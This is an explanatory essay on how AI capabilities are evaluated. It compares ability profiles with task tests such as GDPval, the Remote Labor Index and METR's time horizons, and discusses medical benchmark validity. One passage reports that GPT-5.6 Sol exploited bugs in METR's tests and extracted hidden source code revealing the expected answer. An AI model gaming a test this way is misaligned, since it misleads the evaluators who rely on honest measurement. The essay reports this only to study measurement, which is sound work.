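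Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average level, at 3.70, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.38. The other four systems averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. The six systems had similar relative strengths and weaknesses. Averaged over all six, semantic memory (knowledge of facts) was highest at 5.59, and planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence were lowest, at 1.99, 1.22 and 0.29. The largest gap between the top two systems was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 2.37.

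The figure of 5.59 is an extrapolation, because no item in the test has a demand of 5 on any ability and very few have a demand of 4. The soft minimum adds to the uncertainty because a strong ability is rarely the bottleneck, so the results contain little information about how strong it is. The estimates for the five strongest abilities are about twice as uncertain as those for the three weakest.

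Comparing abilities within a profile is also risky, because the same level may not mean the same thing for two abilities. With a stricter rubric for facts and a more lenient one for objects, the same answers could have produced a much smaller gap between semantic memory and object permanence. Comparing systems on one ability avoids this problem, so the finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro plans better than the other five is more reliable than the finding that all six are worse at planning than at remembering facts.

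The items were also mostly text and involved little long-term planning or tool use. The researchers tested each model without a harness, so the profiles describe the models alone. Adding a program that tracks where objects are, for example, could make up for a model's poor object permanence.

### From profiles to jobs

The researchers surveyed employees to find out which abilities matter at work, and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as problem solving and building rapport. For each chosen activity, they imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. The researchers used these points as weights to calculate how well each system's profile suited each activity.

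Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was consistently second. The employees gave most of their points to planning, memory and language regardless of the activity, so the weights hardly changed the order. A company choosing among these six systems would have made nearly the same decision using a single overall score. A detailed profile would be more useful if the systems had different strengths or the jobs had more distinct requirements.

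The scores also don't predict how often a system will succeed, because the employees rated how important each ability was compared with the others, but not how much of it the work demands. Planning an office party and planning an evacuation might both get 40 points for planning, although the evacuation needs a much better planner. Prunty and colleagues suggest rating workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test items, which would allow predictions, and then checking these against what happens when companies use the systems.

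## Is it enough to test the tasks themselves?

A hospital that wants software to find fractures in wrist X-rays can run the software on 2,000 X-rays with known diagnoses and count the errors. It doesn't need to know whether the software has spatial ability. When the job is known in advance and the buyer can collect a representative sample of cases, a theory of abilities seems to add nothing to the decision.

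### The case for testing tasks alone

An ability estimate rests on more assumptions than a task score. The evaluator has to define the ability, rate how much of it each item demands and choose a combination rule, and could get any of these wrong. A hospital that tests a model on a sample of X-rays has to assume only that next year's X-rays will resemble that sample, and it can check this by sampling again next year.

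Testing the whole task can also reveal problems that separate ability tests miss. In *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Elliott points out that a system may fail because one of its capabilities is inadequate or because its capabilities don't work well together. Only a test of the complete task shows whether the capabilities work well together.

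A task score is also harder to misread than a claim about an ability. Readers know what "the software missed 12 of 400 fractures" means, though the figure may be a poor guide to next year's performance. If they are told that "the software reasons well about space," they have to guess what else it can do.

Evaluators can predict performance on one task from another without naming an ability. In their study of translated benchmarks, Thellmann and colleagues asked only whether one observable score could substitute for another. At best, the translated and local tests ranked two models in the same order about 95% of the time. This fell to about 75% for questions about Swedish people and events, so the method depends on how much content the two tasks share.

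Hernández-Orallo advocates ability-oriented evaluation for general systems, but he considers task-specific evaluation right for applications such as engineering, medicine and military devices. He complains that researchers doing task-specific evaluation often sample the tasks badly, which is a reason to improve the sampling.

### Work samples

Evaluators can test large language models on samples of paid work, even though the models are not specialised systems. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks that professionals based on their own work. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP, and from each they chose up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. This gave them 44 occupations. Evaluators can defend choosing occupations by pay, but nobody has a similar basis for choosing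 among kinds of planning.

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts in the occupation compared a model's product with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. They sometimes had clues, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional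 standards.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks (220 in the published comparison) | 240 projects |
| Time a professional needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Best result at launch, 2025 | 47.6% as good as the professional's or better | 2.5% as good as the freelancer's or better |

Both tests compare AI systems with professionals on real work, and their first results came out at about the same time. But the GDPval result alone could suggest that models were close to replacing office workers, and the other result alone that they were almost useless. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of work tested. They describe GDPval as covering activities that many professions share, such as writing and web search, while their own projects include much more design, audio and video. A task score is therefore harder to misread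 than a claim about reasoning only if people say which tasks it came from.

Judging work samples is also harder than counting missed fractures. On GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94%, but nearly every project failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Scores have since risen. In updated GDPval results, the top model matched or beat professionals on roughly 74% of tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 reached an automation rate of 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

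Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses Elo, the relative rating system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, graders should prefer Opus 5.5's work in about 82% of comparisons between the two. The ratings don't show how often either model matches a professional.

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't mean that a model could take over a job. GDPval tasks come with the full context, and models did worse when the researchers left some of it out. GDPval excludes work that depends on talking to colleagues or on extensive unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve other people. Brand and Burnham (2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*) expect models that improve on such benchmarks to be more useful in practice, but they consider the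 tasks too self-contained to show that AI can do all the work of a digital profession.

Less tidy tasks seem to be much harder. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, describes a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026. In its finance tasks, an agent must find what it needs among thousands of files. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 12%. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6 Astra would lead if the test left out the three affected fields. A customer who will face the same filters should count a refusal as a failure, but a refusal is weak evidence about what the model can do.

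### METR's time horizon

Percentages from different sets of tasks are hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, orders tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The researchers first time human experts on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as:

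P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time t doubles. Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.6. The model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so its horizon is two hours at 50% reliability but 24 minutes at 80%. Both figures refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model spends working.

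*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put OpenAI o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

Growth at this rate soon leaves a test with too few hard tasks. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The version it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer. If a model solves most of those 31, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is longer than nearly all the tasks in the suite, so it has to be estimated by extending the curve.

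The human times are also uncertain. Errors in them flatten the fitted curve, which puts the 50% point at too long a task length for the strongest models. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

The scoring rule can matter even more. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Suppose a model gets 12 of 20 long tasks right, six of them by such shortcuts. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator accepts those six successes, 30% if she counts them as failures and 43% if she discards those tasks. METR said its measurement of the model's horizon depended heavily on this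 choice.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, one new task required models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

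### Is a time horizon a construct in disguise?

METR's formula has the same form as the simplest model in item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the test-taker's ability and the logarithm of the human time in place of the item's difficulty. Like the high jumper's two metres, the horizon is a level on a scale of demand, and people use it to predict success on tasks the AI model hasn't tried.

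The horizon varies too much between kinds of task to be a measure of general ability. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR says that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual tasks. METR also mentions a set of paid software jobs on which price, which should reflect the hours of work, did not correlate with a model's success.

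The time a person needs for a task combines everything the task demands into a single number. Two tasks may each take two hours, one because it needs careful reading and the other because it needs many small mouse movements. A time horizon is a good summary of a model's performance on a named collection of tasks. But saying that a model "can do two-hour tasks" without naming the collection treats the horizon as a construct, and that claim needs the same kind of validation as a claim about reasoning.

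Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon greatly overstates what models can do in real research. He reports that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a serious objection to the extrapolations, though the slower growth may partly reflect staff giving the models messier work as they came to trust them. Naam proposes collecting more data on real work, so his criticism is an argument for better task testing.

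### When the next task is different

The hospital's software will only process wrist X-rays. But if the hospital buys a general assistant to summarise letters, staff will soon ask it to check a dose or draft a complaint. Hernández-Orallo suggests that AI could be defined as making machines "do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Evaluators cannot sample the assistant's future tasks if nobody has thought of them yet.

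Testing a broad sample of tasks helps somewhat. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that models mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. A model that does better on a large sample is therefore likely to do better on similar work. But the hospital still can't infer from this whether the assistant can check a dose.

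Success on one task can be a poor predictor of success on another, even when both seem to need the same knowledge. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested this with MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis, and the researchers searched a large medical centre's records for ten patients whose doctors had written down the same one in their assessment and plan. They compared seven models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the patients' cases.

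The table gives results for four of the models. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming every question counts equally.

| Model | Exam | Records | Records, if right on the exam question | Records, if wrong on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

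GPT-4 scored much higher than Llama 3 on the exam but much lower on the records. Across all seven models, accuracy on the exam and accuracy on the records have a correlation of about −0.06, so a hospital that chose a model by its exam score would have done no better than one that chose at random. Seven models are too few to rule out a relation.

Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a correct exam answer is weak evidence of how a model will do on similar patients, because accuracy after a correct answer is not much higher than accuracy overall. That comparison understates the link, since the overall figure includes the questions the model got right. PMY MedLlama got about 45% of the matching patients right when it had answered the exam question correctly, and only about 9% when it hadn't. For GPT-4 the difference was three percentage points. The exam can therefore help predict which cases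 a particular model will get right, even if it is useless for choosing between models.

Some of the drop has causes other than a lack of medical knowledge. Only the exam offers a list of answers, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the records. Alaa and colleagues also admit that two patients with the same diagnosis may not be similar cases.

Someone who favours testing tasks alone could argue that these results support their view, because the mistake was to treat an exam as evidence about clinical work. On this view, the hospital should have tested the models on its records from the start. But Alaa and colleagues say that many hospitals won't share their records because they fear breaking privacy rules. They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only how well each benchmark predicts performance on those records. Other researchers would then have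 evidence about which exams to trust.

### Using both kinds of evidence

Elliott wants to combine tests of capabilities with tests of tasks. For language, he suggests tests ranging from vocabulary questions and Winograd schemas, through reading passages with written answers, to a work test from German vocational training. In that test, a technician spends several hours building a device from drawings and discusses the work aloud. If a system failed the work test, the simpler tests would help show whether language was the problem.

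Burnell and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. They expect cognitive tests to explain failures and guide improvements, and tests of complete workflows to inform deployment decisions and predict economic effects. They don't mean to replace the workflow tests, and cite GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as examples. Prunty and colleagues compare their ability profiles to an aptitude test, which can help employers shortlist applicants but doesn't replace a probationary period.

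Prunty and colleagues add that how predictable a system's failures are can matter more than how rare they are. Suppose one system gets 10% of invoices wrong at random, while another gets 15% wrong, all of them in foreign currencies. A company using the second system could have a person handle the foreign-currency invoices, but with the first it would have to check every invoice. An ability profile might reveal such a pattern, though so would sorting the task results by currency. The profile is more useful when the company wants to know whether the same weakness will affect the system's work on contracts or payroll.

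| Decision | What task tests can support | What ability tests can support |
|---|---|---|
| Use a system for a known job | The decision itself, if the sample is fair | Whether a trial is worth running |
| Repair a system that fails | Where and how often it fails | Which ability is weak, unless the fault lies in how abilities work together |
| Choose the next job to try | A guess about very similar jobs | A shortlist of jobs for trials |
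| Allow work that nobody has foreseen | Little, beyond general reliability | A prediction, if the profile has predicted other new tasks |
| Judge whether AI could take over an occupation | Which self-contained parts it can do | Which of the other parts may be out of reach |

Some decisions concern work that evaluators can describe but cannot fully sample. In September 2026, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, its developer. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, which is close to the research Anthropic does. Another used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test reasoning that researchers need in many situations, including ones no task list would contain.
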